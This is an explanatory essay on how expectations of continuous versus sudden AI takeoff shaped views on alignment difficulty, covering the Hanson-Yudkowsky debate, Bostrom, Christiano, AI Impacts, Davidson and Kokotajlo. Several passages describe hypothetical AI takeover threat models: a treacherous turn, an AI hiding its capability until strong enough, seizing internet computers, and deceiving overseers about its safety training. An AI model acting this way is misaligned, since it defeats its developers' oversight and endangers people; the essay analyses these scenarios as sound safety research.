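# How expectations of continuous AI takeoff moderated views on the difficulty of alignment

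## What did the 2008 debate claim about takeoff, and why did a sudden one make alignment look so hard?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. AI takeoff is the transition from AI with modest influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. Writers on AI risk usually discuss the two together because how gradual the takeoff is largely determines how much practice people get at alignment before a mistake would be irreversible.

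In 2008, the best-known argument that AI would cause catastrophe assumed that one project's AI would suddenly improve itself and leave the rest of the world behind. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace published arguments for a smoother path in 2018, and from then on many safety researchers came to expect gradual progress spread across many developers. A good number of them also came to think alignment was less difficult, meaning that ordinary research, testing and correction were more likely to work on very capable systems. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) mostly did not adopt these views.

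People use "fast takeoff" to mean three different things. The first is a discontinuity, a single advance far above the past trend, worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. A continuous takeoff has no large discontinuities, and a slightly weaker system precedes each stronger one. The second is a takeoff that takes little calendar time. Such a takeoff can still be continuous, as when a capability steadily doubles every week. The third is a local takeoff, in which one project outgrows everyone else before they can react. In a worldwide takeoff, many firms and countries advance together. A takeoff that is both sudden and local is nicknamed "foom".

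### Yudkowsky's argument for an explosion

In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the organisation that later became MIRI, argued about "foom", a sudden leap in AI capability, on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky expected that at some point an AI would make a fast, local leap in capability. The leap would take weeks or hours and result in an AI that could deliver in a short time what would take humans decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky remarked that most people who disliked the scenario objected to its speed, but Hanson objected to the claim that the leap would be local.

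The argument begins with what Yudkowsky called optimisation power. Rearranging a car's atoms at random would almost never produce anything that travels, so a process that produces cars is hitting a tiny target in an enormous space of possible arrangements. The smaller the targets a process can hit, the more optimisation power it has. Natural selection has some optimisation power, but it works without foresight and needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, whereas a human programmer can put together a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

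Yudkowsky argued that the products of optimisation had almost never improved the process that produced them. A better amoeba, for example, doesn't change how mutation and selection work. One of the rare but important exceptions was sex, which changed how selection itself works and began a new epoch in evolution. Science is a weaker exception because it teaches people how to think, but their brains still have the same parts as when farming began.

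Recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI, would end this separation. Suppose an AI stores its memories with some algorithm X, and its programmers ask it for a better one. If it succeeds, it can install the new algorithm in itself and bring a slightly better mind to the next task. Yudkowsky compared this change to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If you spend the interest each year, your total receipts grow in a straight line, y = mt. If you buy more bonds with it, growth depends on what you already hold, dy/dt = my, which gives exponential growth, y = e^(mt). Human knowledge already grows roughly exponentially while human brains stay the same. If the knowledge could improve the brains as well, it should grow much faster.

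Yudkowsky insisted that an AI's self-improvement would die out if it did not explode. A compiler (a program that translates code for the machine) can optimise its own code once, gain perhaps 50% in speed, and never improve itself again. EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could revise its own rules of thumb, made a few useful revisions and then stopped improving. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which fades if each neutron leads to 0.9994 further neutrons and grows without limit if each leads to 1.0006, although the underlying physics is the same. He thought a gentle takeoff would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right shape, and he called this narrow requirement the "soft takeoff keyhole".

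This is the part of the argument most open to objection. In the comments under *Hard Takeoff* (2008), the post in which Yudkowsky developed the point, one reader objected that m in the equation can take any value and that no value marks a border between slow and fast. The mathematics supports this objection. If dy/dt = y^p, growth continues forever at a falling percentage rate when p is below 1, is exponential when p equals 1, and reaches infinity in finite time when p is above 1. So there is a wide range of exponents for which the AI neither stalls nor explodes. Another reader asked how someone who declined to predict the trajectory could rule out a gentle one. Yudkowsky answered that you may not know where the asteroid Apophis will go and still know that the region it must pass through to hit the Earth is small. That is a fair reply if you have some independent idea of how the possible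 trajectories are distributed, but the dispute was largely about whether anyone did.

Yudkowsky said he was not claiming that the equations described a real AI. He based his separate argument mostly on evolution. Selection pressure on the hominid line was roughly constant, and getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain is also only about three times larger than expected for a primate of our size. So even a search process as crude as evolution had not met diminishing returns in improving brains, at least up to the human level. Hanson wrote that he had yet to comprehend this argument. His difficulty is understandable, because the lack of diminishing returns up to the human level does not by itself show how quickly an AI would find large improvements above it.

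*Hard Takeoff* also lists ways to get a jump that have little to do with recursion:

- **More hardware at once.** An AI on a thousand processors is improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. Then it takes over the badly defended computers on the internet, or rents a great many. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years would become five.
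- **Unused speed.** Neurons fire about a hundred times a second and the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles. Once somebody learned to use that hardware for thinking, thought could suddenly move to computer speed.
- **A last missing piece.** Human and chimpanzee brains have not diverged much in gross anatomy, yet only one of the two species has a technological civilisation. Yudkowsky called this a "light suggestion" that general intelligence has a threshold, since five million years leaves time for many small changes.
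- **Insight.** When an AI understands AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook, it can redesign everything that went into it. This was the point at which he expected the real foom.

Some of his colleagues thought similarly. Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), considered the range of scenarios without a fairly rapid takeoff comparatively small, though not negligible.

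### Why one project

Yudkowsky expected an explosion of this kind to produce a single winner, rather than advance all AI developers together, because he thought AI systems of different designs could not easily share what they had learned. Two AIs that looked at the same apple would each form their own concept of it, and from then on they would in effect think in different languages. Sharing knowledge would be awkward even if they ran the same source code. Between different architectures it looked hopeless to Yudkowsky in 2008, when researchers could get databases of recorded chess games but nobody sold ready-made understanding that another program could plug in. Improvements to source code would be even harder to share, so an AI's improvements would stay within it and compound there.

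Yudkowsky was unusually clear about what would count against his view. He did not think programmers could steadily improve an AI that did little self-modification until it reached human ability, passed the smartest people and went mildly beyond them, all without an intelligence explosion. He also did not expect a large population of specialised AIs, each better than humans in its own field, to trade skills and grow together. He allowed that an AI might climb smoothly to *average* human ability, but conceded that this would count against him to some degree.

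In these posts, Yudkowsky also supposed, for argument's sake, that he was wrong about locality and that a whole community of AIs shared its improvements. Humans would still be in trouble, he wrote, because nobody can install the improvements in a biological brain. Humanity would be like a country that cannot adopt any of the new technology. On this reasoning, a shared takeoff would protect humans only if the AIs wanted to help.

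### Hanson's argument for shared progress

Hanson opened by asking what would persuade someone to invest in UberTool, an imaginary firm seeking venture capital. The firm has a set of tools that help to improve one another, and it plans to keep improving them in private until it can suddenly take over most of the world's industries. The nearest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Engelbart had the key ideas decades early, but Hanson thought that even a look at modern software would not have helped him much. Useful tools also take thousands of small insights, Hanson argued, and those come from a large community of builders and users.

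Hanson held the same view of minds. He drew on Lenat, who after EURISKO had gone on to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat concluded that AI learns slowly mainly because it knows so little, and that architecture, the overall design, is overrated. If intelligence consists mostly of content, there is no central part that a project can improve to make everything else better. In a later post Hanson mocked the alternative by imagining a "city-ularity", in which geniuses discover the deep theory of cities, build the perfect one and take over the world with the profits. Nobody expects this, because making a city work depends on getting a great many details right.

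Yudkowsky thought Cyc was worthless because its hand-coded knowledge was only labels with no understanding behind them, and his view of Cyc has held up better than Hanson's. But content can be important even if hand-coding it is a mistake, because a system can need an enormous amount of knowledge and get it by learning.

Hanson replied that Yudkowsky's argument about trade between AIs drew on visionaries and academics, who like to start from scratch. He said that new technologies first appear in many styles and then converge. Commercial developers have strong reasons to match standards, and those who share improvements tend to beat those who don't. He also listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when early wins help a firm win again. It narrows when firms need each other's products,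 when they share standards, and when information leaks. One early form of life seems to have eliminated all its rivals. Farming and industry spread when information leaked more easily, and their results were much less lopsided. Hanson suggested that anyone who feared a single dominant AI should promote whatever narrows the gap. This advice concerns industrial structure and doesn't address how to give an AI good values.

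Hanson's other evidence was the long record of economic growth, which he described as a series of exponential modes. Growth held a steady rate for a long time, then jumped to a much faster one, first with the arrival of humans, then with farming and then with industry. He used the size and spacing of these jumps to forecast the next, which he expected to come from brain emulations, human minds copied into software. Yudkowsky took the forecast to imply a world economy that doubles every month, while Hanson later put the current doubling time at about fifteen years. So although Hanson was the gradualist in the 2008 debate, he expected extremely fast change and denied only that one small project would control it.

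In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, the statistician Häggström (2013) thought three jumps were too small a data set to support much, particularly with so little explanation of why the pattern should continue. He found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing overall, but was less sure that Yudkowsky had answered the case of Engelbart. A word processor helps with research, and better research yields better word processors, yet that loop did not explode. The reason may be that writing is only about 2% of research, so even an infinitely good word processor can save no more than that. Häggström supposed that thinking makes up 90%. By the same arithmetic, infinitely fast thinking would speed up research only tenfold, because the remaining tenth would become the bottleneck. The explosion would continue only if the AI also found ways around the slow logistics and experiments, which Häggström thought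 it might.

### The debate after 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011 but didn't settle the matter. In 2013 Yudkowsky set out his side more systematically in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked what returns an AI gets on cognitive investment, meaning how much extra thinking it gets back when it puts a given amount of thinking into improving its own thinking. He quoted a 2010 survey by Anders Sandberg, who complained of a "notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur.

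Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later retrospective on the argument, highlights the report's partly imaginary exchange between Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil about Moore's law. Kurzweil expected chips to keep improving at the old pace even after superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied by supposing that the minds designing the chips ran a million times faster than ours. They would do a year of thinking in thirty-one seconds, so if chip design is mostly thinking, the next generation of chips would surely not still take them a year and a half. This is a strong argument that trends from the human era need not continue. It shows less about continuity, since a steady increase in the designers' speed would bend the trend smoothly, and it does not address locality.

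That last gap bothered Hanson most. In a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, he asked again how one small project could improve software faster than everyone else put together. Better software may well help to write better software, but it does so outside the project too. If the project shares its advances, others catch up, and if it keeps them secret, it gives up the revenue and outside improvements that would help it grow. Hanson later added, in a list of reasons that Luke Muehlhauser reproduced, that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses and that humans probably beat other primates mainly by sharing culture. The point about culture bears directly on the chimpanzee comparison, because if a small difference in brains let humans accumulate what others had learned, then the apparent jump was a whole population's gain in the capacity for sharing.

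### From a jump to a catastrophe

*Superintelligence* (2014) prompted Hanson's 2014 post. In it, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, presented the version of the argument that most people encountered. He sorted takeoffs by duration. Fast ones take minutes, hours or days, moderate ones take months or years, and slow ones take decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. He also defined a "crossover", the point past which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement, and a "civilization baseline", where the system matches the combined intellect of humanity. Because he sorted only by duration, a system that climbs smoothly from the crossover to the baseline in three days counts as fast, even though a slightly weaker version existed an hour before each stronger one.

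A fast takeoff is supposed to give one project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world. Bostrom expected the gaps between AI projects to resemble the gaps between nations in building nuclear weapons or rockets, which were years or decades long. If the whole takeoff lasts weeks, the leader finishes before the runner-up begins. This does not require a discontinuity. If two projects follow the same smooth exponential curve six months apart, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 raised to the lag divided by the doubling time. That factor is about 1.4 if capability doubles every year, 64 if it doubles every month, and about 67 million if it doubles every week. This calculation assumes that nothing passes from the leader to the follower during those six months, which Hanson disputed. Even a real discontinuity gives no lasting lead if it comes from an idea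 that rivals can copy within days. A takeover by a single project therefore depends on both a lead that stays with that project and growth that is fast compared with the lag. In a review of *Superintelligence*, Miles Brundage considered it unsettled whether one project would outstrip all others, for much the same reason that Hanson gave.

A sudden takeoff also removes the chance to learn from failures. Engineers normally build something, watch it fail, and apply the lesson to the next version. If AI goes from harmless to overwhelming in one step, there is no suitable version to learn from. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* describes this as having "one critical try", and calls such scenarios improbable but the most obviously dangerous. The difficulty comes from the jump being discontinuous rather than local, since a jump that happened in every laboratory in the same week would leave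 people just as unpractised. Great final capability is enough to make the last failure fatal, but it does not by itself remove the earlier, survivable ones.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that his argument did not need a takeoff of one week and would hold for one of two years. He was counting in steps of computation. A processor of the time could perform about 10^15 consecutive operations in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century, so the whole range is narrow on a machine's scale. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that they were still talking about a local foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. A two-year takeoff would therefore come without warning only if a single project kept it secret. A two-year takeoff in public view would be a different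 situation, and the 2008 posts contain much less about it.

Bostrom called the remaining danger the treacherous turn, in which a misaligned AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on its developers once it is strong enough to succeed. Hanson had wondered during the debate whether an AI's creators could see what it wanted by slowing its growth as it neared the human level. This might fail because an AI that knows it is being observed has every incentive to look cooperative. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI's IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and the AI calculates that it needs 800 to build a weapon that would kill everyone. Its best plan is to lie low for a year. Its growth is smooth, and outsiders see a jump only because it hides what it can do. A treacherous turn therefore requires an AI that has bad aims, understands its own situation and eventually becomes strong enough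 to succeed. It doesn't require a discontinuity, and it requires a local lead only to the extent that rival AIs might otherwise expose or stop the AI. With a discontinuity, though, developers would not encounter weaker deceptive AIs first. On a continuous path, some AIs might be inclined to deceive their developers but too clumsy to get away with it, and somebody might catch one.

### The task as it looked then

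If all of this was right, researchers had to solve alignment in theory, before the system existed, and get it right the first time. Astral Codex Ten says they would have to prepare the theory "blindly" and load it into the AI as soon as there was one. The picture's one attraction was that whoever built the first such AI would have complete control of the process and, if they were careful enough, could do everything properly without having to persuade governments or competitors.

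Yudkowsky thought researchers had to understand intelligence before they built an AI. By default, he expected researchers with shallow insight to build one that patched itself haphazardly. Its values would drift until it became clever enough to protect them, and then they would become permanent. He described a man who praised neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky answered that not knowing how your AI works is bad, and that you cannot predict that anything good will come of it. Even good behaviour in testing, he thought, could not guarantee that the AI had the right values. Instead of writing in their own values, the programmers also had to specify a way to work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

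Human values would be hard to specify, and good behaviour under test would be weak evidence of good aims, whatever the speed of takeoff. A sudden takeoff made alignment look harder still because it imposed a deadline, left nothing to practise on and allowed only one attempt. Under those conditions, it made sense for Yudkowsky to want proof, before anyone switched an AI on, that its values would survive a billion successive rewrites of its own code.

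## What did Christiano and Grace argue in 2018?

Ten years after the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate, Katja Grace was disappointed by how rarely people had changed each other's minds about takeoff. She ran AI Impacts, a small research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, and she thought much of the evidence existed only in personal conversations. She began writing down reasons to expect a jump in AI progress around the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work). AI Impacts put the collection online on 23 February 2018 as *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. It gives a reply to each reason and usually a note on what would make the reason convincing.

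Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, had much the same idea at the same time and published his essay the next day. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that AI would probably transform the world through continuous acceleration across the economy or a large firm, rather than through a breakthrough inside a small group.

In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, a post introducing the list, Grace (2018) wrote that she was probably missing something, since many people who had thought about the subject gave a local takeoff substantial probability. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short companion post, Christiano also suspected that his list left out the real intuitions behind the opposing view or stated them badly.

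### A definition in terms of economic growth

Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world economic output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with 100% for doubling in one. Christiano took current growth to be about 3% a year, at which output doubles in roughly 23 years. In the fast takeoff he was arguing against, growth would go from 3% to 3,000% without a period of growth around 30% in between.

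The definition is easy to bet on, but it doesn't quite separate smooth takeoffs from sudden ones. Christiano later worked through a simple case in which AI can replace human labour perfectly, so that total output is the sum of human and AI output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI starts that year producing as much as all humans together, because the total then rises from 1 + 1 to 1 + 3. Four years earlier, AI was producing an eighty-first as much as humans, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. A little growth in human output makes this a full doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

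If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI is producing only half as much as humans. Total output has grown by only about 50% over the preceding four years, plus any growth in human output, so the takeoff counts as fast. AI output grows as a smooth exponential in both cases. In general, if AI output grows by a factor of g each year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches 1/(g − 2) of human output, and the boundary between slow and fast takeoff is close to g = 3. Christiano thought faster AI growth than this could still count as a slow takeoff, because humans and AI systems produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, which raises output earlier.

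Christiano later recalled giving fast takeoff about a 30% chance when he wrote the essay, and Astral Codex Ten afterwards reported about one in three. He subsequently raised it to 40–50%. This was a smaller move towards Yudkowsky's view than it sounds, because almost all of that probability was on worlds near the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. He put less than 10% on AI leaping to great power without a period in which weaker systems mattered.

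### Why a "slow" takeoff has more impact earlier

Christiano used "slow takeoff" to mean that AI would have a larger effect on the world before superintelligence arrived, though people often heard it as a prediction that powerful AI was a long way off. Two forecasters can agree on the year superintelligence will arrive and still disagree about takeoff speed. The one who expects a slow takeoff thinks AI will already have changed the economy and the balance of military power by then, while the one who expects a fast takeoff thinks the preceding years will look fairly ordinary.

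Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) revisited the essay in a long written discussion. Yudkowsky objected that the date of superintelligence isn't fixed, because it depends on the same beliefs about how AI improves. People who expected a slow takeoff usually also expected large effects later, counting from 2021. On his graph, the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and it reaches the same height afterwards. His objection is fair as a point about calendar dates, but it doesn't affect Christiano's claim about the order of events, which was the part that mattered for planning. Christiano imagined people dealing with AGI in a world where "everything is already going crazy", while his opponents imagined them dealing with it in a world much like that of 2018.

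The word "slow" continued to cause confusion. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the author urges readers to say "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because outsiders will predictably take "slow" to mean longer timelines. The author thought "continuous" and "discontinuous" would also work but had too many syllables to catch on.

### The slightly worse version

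Christiano's central argument rests on two claims. The first is that somebody will probably build a slightly less intelligent AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build. The second is that this earlier AI would transform the world almost as much, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. If both claims are right, the most powerful AI would arrive in a world that weaker systems had already changed, and its owner would be ahead of rivals who already had those weaker systems.

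Christiano thought even the weaker systems would be powerful. He wrote that an AI only as far along as a chimpanzee is relative to a human, but built to be useful, would almost certainly be enough to take over the world of 2018. It would not have a decisive strategic advantage in the world where it actually appeared, because competitors would have something nearly as good.

The argument is also economic. If a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that would merely transform it. The investors would have had six months of enormous profits. A government that wants a military advantage would have a similar reason to act earlier, and if it did, it could use that advantage to take the later project's assets.

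Christiano's argument only works if people see the opportunity and pay for it, which he expected them to do. In the 2021 discussion he put spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year and guessed that it would eventually reach trillions. He agreed that a neglected field can improve abruptly when someone finally puts money into it, but he expected no neglected fields to be left by the time of AGI. He also thought a hard takeoff, contrary to his forecast, would be very likely if people were unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the AI could do, and then one day changed their minds.

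Yudkowsky thought the argument failed at its second premise. He agreed that there is always some earlier system, but denied that a system with 95% of the technology need have even 10% of the impact. No earlier cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas had a tenth of its transactions, he said, and chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but have not built spaceships. Bitcoin is a weak example against Christiano, since hardly anybody was spending money on cryptocurrencies before it existed. But it shows that "slightly worse" is ambiguous. A version can be slightly worse in its design and useless in practice, while Christiano's argument needs versions that are only slightly less capable. Christiano thought competition would supply these, because developers build things to be useful at every stage.

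### Why AGI might be an exception

AI Impacts asked how often technological progress jumps at all. A jump in computer chess ratings in 2007 was worth a bit over five years of earlier progress. Across technology generally, jumps worth more than about ten years of earlier progress seemed to be rare, so the remaining question was whether AGI had some special feature that made one likely. AI Impacts responded to each proposed feature in a similar way, arguing that if the feature reliably caused jumps, they should have turned up elsewhere.

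Recursive self-improvement was the centre of the 2008 case. AI Impacts noted that it isn't strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, though it could look much like one from outside. AI Impacts replied that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely move fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. It would have found the argument strong if someone gave good reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or if a quantitative model of the variables implied very fast growth. This is one of the less developed replies on the list. AI Impacts said that it knew of no such arguments but that candidates probably existed, and Yudkowsky had tried to give one in his 2013 work on returns to cognitive investment.

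Christiano replied that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it becomes very good at it. Yudkowsky returned to his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, where multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 give very different results. The comparison leaves out how long each round of multiplication takes. At a factor of 1.001, a quantity needs about 700 rounds to double. Those rounds take very little time in a chain reaction, but they would take nearly sixty years if each were a month of research. Sixty years is not a forecast, since the factor would presumably rise as AI got better at research, but it shows that passing 1 does not by itself determine how fast AI improves.

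Christiano estimated the speed of takeoff differently, starting from the measurable rate at which human researchers already improve AI. He argued that AI will overtake them when it improves AI about as fast as they do, so takeoff should begin at roughly the pace of human-led progress. He guessed that AI would then take about a year to double its impact, and asked why it should overtake humans only once it was doubling in ten seconds. This seems right if AI takes over research piece by piece, but it would be wrong if AI contributed almost nothing until it could do all of the research.

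Another proposal was that intelligence rests on one simple algorithm, so whoever found it would gain a great deal at once. AI Impacts listed a few reasons to suspect this: evolution found intelligence relatively quickly, the mental moves required to play Go might be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires, and deep learning might already be the algorithm. The last possibility doesn't obviously help the case for a jump. If researchers already have the algorithm, they mainly lack hardware, which they would normally accumulate gradually. Against the possibility that they don't have it, AI Impacts argued that people have invented many simple things and seldom caused jumps by doing so. It wanted evidence that intelligence is unusually simple among innovations, and that very simple innovations tend to cause jumps that earlier searches had missed.

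Christiano questioned why AGI should depend on a "secret sauce". He also considered a threshold of universality, past which a system can go on learning until it can do anything. He thought AI would cross any such threshold well before it transformed the world, because universality would be so useful that designers would accept slow or expensive systems to get it. The first universal systems would therefore be poor ones. AI Impacts made a similar point about hardware. If adding processors brought outsized gains, developers would be unlikely to leave that until last, so any AI near human level would already be running on a very large number of them.

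### Copies and leftover computing power

AI Impacts thought it was a confusion to expect a sudden rise in the world's total intelligence just because a project with one AGI could soon have a huge number of copies. Almost every product takes a lot of work the first time and much less after that. A better audio player can spread to millions of computers, but each already has a slightly worse one, so there is no jump. Releasing human-level AI into the world of 2018 would have caused a jump, because nothing comparable was running on the world's computers. But the AI itself would already have been a discontinuity, and copying would only have made its effects larger. Because copying needs some other jump to amplify, AI Impacts gave no separate condition under which the copying argument would be convincing.

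Christiano applied the same reasoning to the speed of deployment. AI in 2018 was slow to deploy because firms had to reorganise around it. A very capable AI might be quick to deploy because it could do the reorganising itself, so systems of intermediate ability should take an intermediate time.

A more technical version of the argument concerns the computing power used at different stages. Searching for a good AI design takes more computation than training one system, and training takes much more than running it. Suppose that training a system uses as much computation as running ten thousand copies for a year. When training finishes, the developers have enough hardware to run those ten thousand copies. AI Impacts replied, much as before, that the developers had the same hardware a little earlier and could run thousands of copies of a slightly worse system on it. The argument becomes strong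 if the search finds a design much better than the previous one, or a first design that is already very powerful compared with other ways of solving the same problems. AI Impacts was less confident in this reply than in its reply about copying in general, and thought it more likely that it had missed a stronger form of the argument. Christiano answered that before anyone can train a very powerful AI, someone else can train a slightly worse one.

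These replies seem largely correct about a jump in the best AI's capabilities, but they leave out how labs deploy their systems. Once a lab finishes training a system, it can immediately run a great many copies, even if the system is only a modest improvement. If the lab keeps the system to itself, outsiders may never see this intermediate version. Running many copies doesn't create a discontinuity in capability, but it shortens the time between a capability existing somewhere and having large effects.

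### New measures and thresholds

Every new technology begins with an infinite jump on some measure, but the measure may be unimportant. The number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production, with little effect on transport. AI Impacts left such cases out of its count of jumps. But perhaps AGI would also start high on a measure that matters. The first aeroplane was forty feet wide, and nobody had to build a series of smaller flying machines first, starting at the width of an atom.

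AI Impacts replied that for any important measure, there is nearly always a broader, related one on which people were already making progress. If AGI suddenly had a new trait that could revolutionise the economy, it would also cause a jump in the ability to turn resources into profit, which people have been improving at for a long time. So if AGI started high on a new measure, this would appear as an ordinary discontinuity in a broader one, and such discontinuities are rare. Humans are also evidence that a working general intelligence can be far from the best possible one. AI Impacts said it would reconsider if someone found a technology that started high on an important measure without a jump in any broader one, if history showed that very valuable technologies tend to start high, or if there were other reasons to expect this of AGI in particular.

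Gradual improvement can still carry someone across a threshold, as when steadily improving boats become able to reach the next island. AI Impacts argued that incentives can prevent a large jump in value for money at such a threshold. It imagined a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful when its bullets pass 500 metres per second. If existing guns manage 100, manufacturers will pay nearly a hundred times the usual cost to reach 500. Bullet speed then jumps, but value for money hardly changes, since the new gun is much better and much more expensive. AI Impacts acknowledged that the argument was theoretical and that it did not know how well supported it was. Nuclear weapons seemed to fit, because they were a clear jump in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

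Human-level ability might be a threshold of this kind, since an AI slightly worse than people at a job may earn little, while one slightly better may take the whole market. AI Impacts thought people's abilities vary too much for this, and a machine's advantage over a person also differs from task to task. AI Impacts would have reconsidered if human ability turned out to span a very narrow range on some important mental dimension.

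Uneven skills are a better reason to worry. A machine can replace a person at a job only when it is good enough at every part of it, and by then it is probably far better than a person at some parts. A self-driving car that is safe enough in all conditions may be vastly better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts answered that this should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. Also, people can often use the machine's strong skills before it has the others. Drivers were already navigating by computer, so self-driving cars would not bring a jump in navigation.

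AI Impacts conceded that this second reply does not cover every skill. A computer that thinks very fast but can't drive safely cannot make a human driver think faster. This matters for AI research. If AI did 95% of the work almost instantly and people did the remaining 5% at their usual pace, research would go about twenty times faster than before, and removing the people could then make it far faster still. Christiano expected that by the time people dropped out of a process, they would be adding modest improvements to it rather than holding it up. That depends on whether developers can reorganise the work so that nothing essential waits for a person. AI Impacts would have taken uneven skills more seriously if it had seen a pattern of such jumps elsewhere, or a reason why people could not make up for the gaps in AI's abilities along the way.

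Christiano's answer to the comparison with chimpanzees also limits his argument. He argued that evolution makes steady progress on whatever it selects for but can change very quickly on other measures, and that human technology does the same. He expected AI's usefulness to improve steadily because developers work hard on it. Hopefully, they don't work on an AI's ability to seize power or hide its intentions. These abilities probably wouldn't appear all at once, since they overlap a good deal with useful ones such as planning and persuasion. Still, the argument gives weaker grounds for expecting them to grow smoothly than for expecting revenue to.

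Yudkowsky objected to the whole method. He asked what people would make of an essay that took fast takeoff as the default and then showed, one by one, that the arguments for slow takeoff might fail. Both texts do get much of their force from the assumption that sudden jumps are rare in technology. If that is true, it is reasonable to demand special evidence for a jump, and none of the listed reasons quite provides it. Without that assumption, the replies mostly show that a jump is not certain.

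### A smooth takeoff can still be short

Even if every reply on the list succeeds, the replies are evidence against jumps and provide little evidence about how long the transition takes. Suppose the world economy doubles in sixteen years, then in eight, four, two and one. This satisfies Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, but only three years pass between the end of the four-year doubling and the end of the one-year doubling. Christiano expected the process to take only a few years and warned that people could easily mishandle it unless they prepared in advance.

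Christiano gave Yudkowsky an even faster example in 2021. At some point AI makes the whole field of AI research go twice as fast. It might take another six months to double the speed again, then three months, and so on. If each doubling took half as long as the last, they would all fit within twelve months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + …). Something would have to slow the acceleration before then, but research speed would still rise without a jump.

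Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares a continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous but which you would still not want to ski down. The post is about a model by Tom Davidson, presented in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. Davidson estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, assuming AGI arrives by 2100.

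| Length of takeoff | Chance, counting tasks across the world economy | Chance, counting tasks in AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | about 10% | not given |
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

Davidson's takeoff looks faster when he measures it across the whole economy because he expected AI to automate AI research first. By the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it could already do more than 20% of the research, which would speed up the rest of the transition. Davidson called his figure for takeoffs under three months especially unreliable. But on his numbers, someone who agrees with Christiano about jumps can reasonably prepare for a takeoff lasting anywhere from less than a year to more than a decade.

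### Kokotajlo's objection to measuring output

A definition based on output also assumes that economic output will reflect AI progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI Futures Project, doubted this. He argued that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come years before or after world output accelerates, and Kokotajlo claimed only that the two dates are loosely connected.

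Faster economic growth and a misaligned AI gaining control would both be effects of improvements in AI, but they might require different abilities and take different amounts of time. To speed up the world economy, firms would have to design new products, test them, build factories and compete with established businesses. A misaligned AI trying to gain control might only need to defeat its opponents. Early on, these could be a small group of researchers, and the AI could defeat them by helping to persuade the authorities that its safety training had worked. An AI might also be too expensive to replace many workers but still be worth a million dollars a day to a political faction. Or rival superpowers might keep their best systems secret, so that little of the most capable AI reached the market.

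Yudkowsky raised a related objection because he expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep AI from doubling world output, however capable it became. He said that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that technology did not cause the rest of the delay. In his main forecast, economic growth stays at about 5% a year until everyone dies, so a slow takeoff never appears in the statistics.

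Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700 European powers dominated the oceans and directly ruled most of the Americas, and he thought it was already fairly clear whose culture would dominate the world. World output did not begin to grow very fast until around 1850. If an AI takeover followed the same course, humans would lose control well before economic growth sped up.

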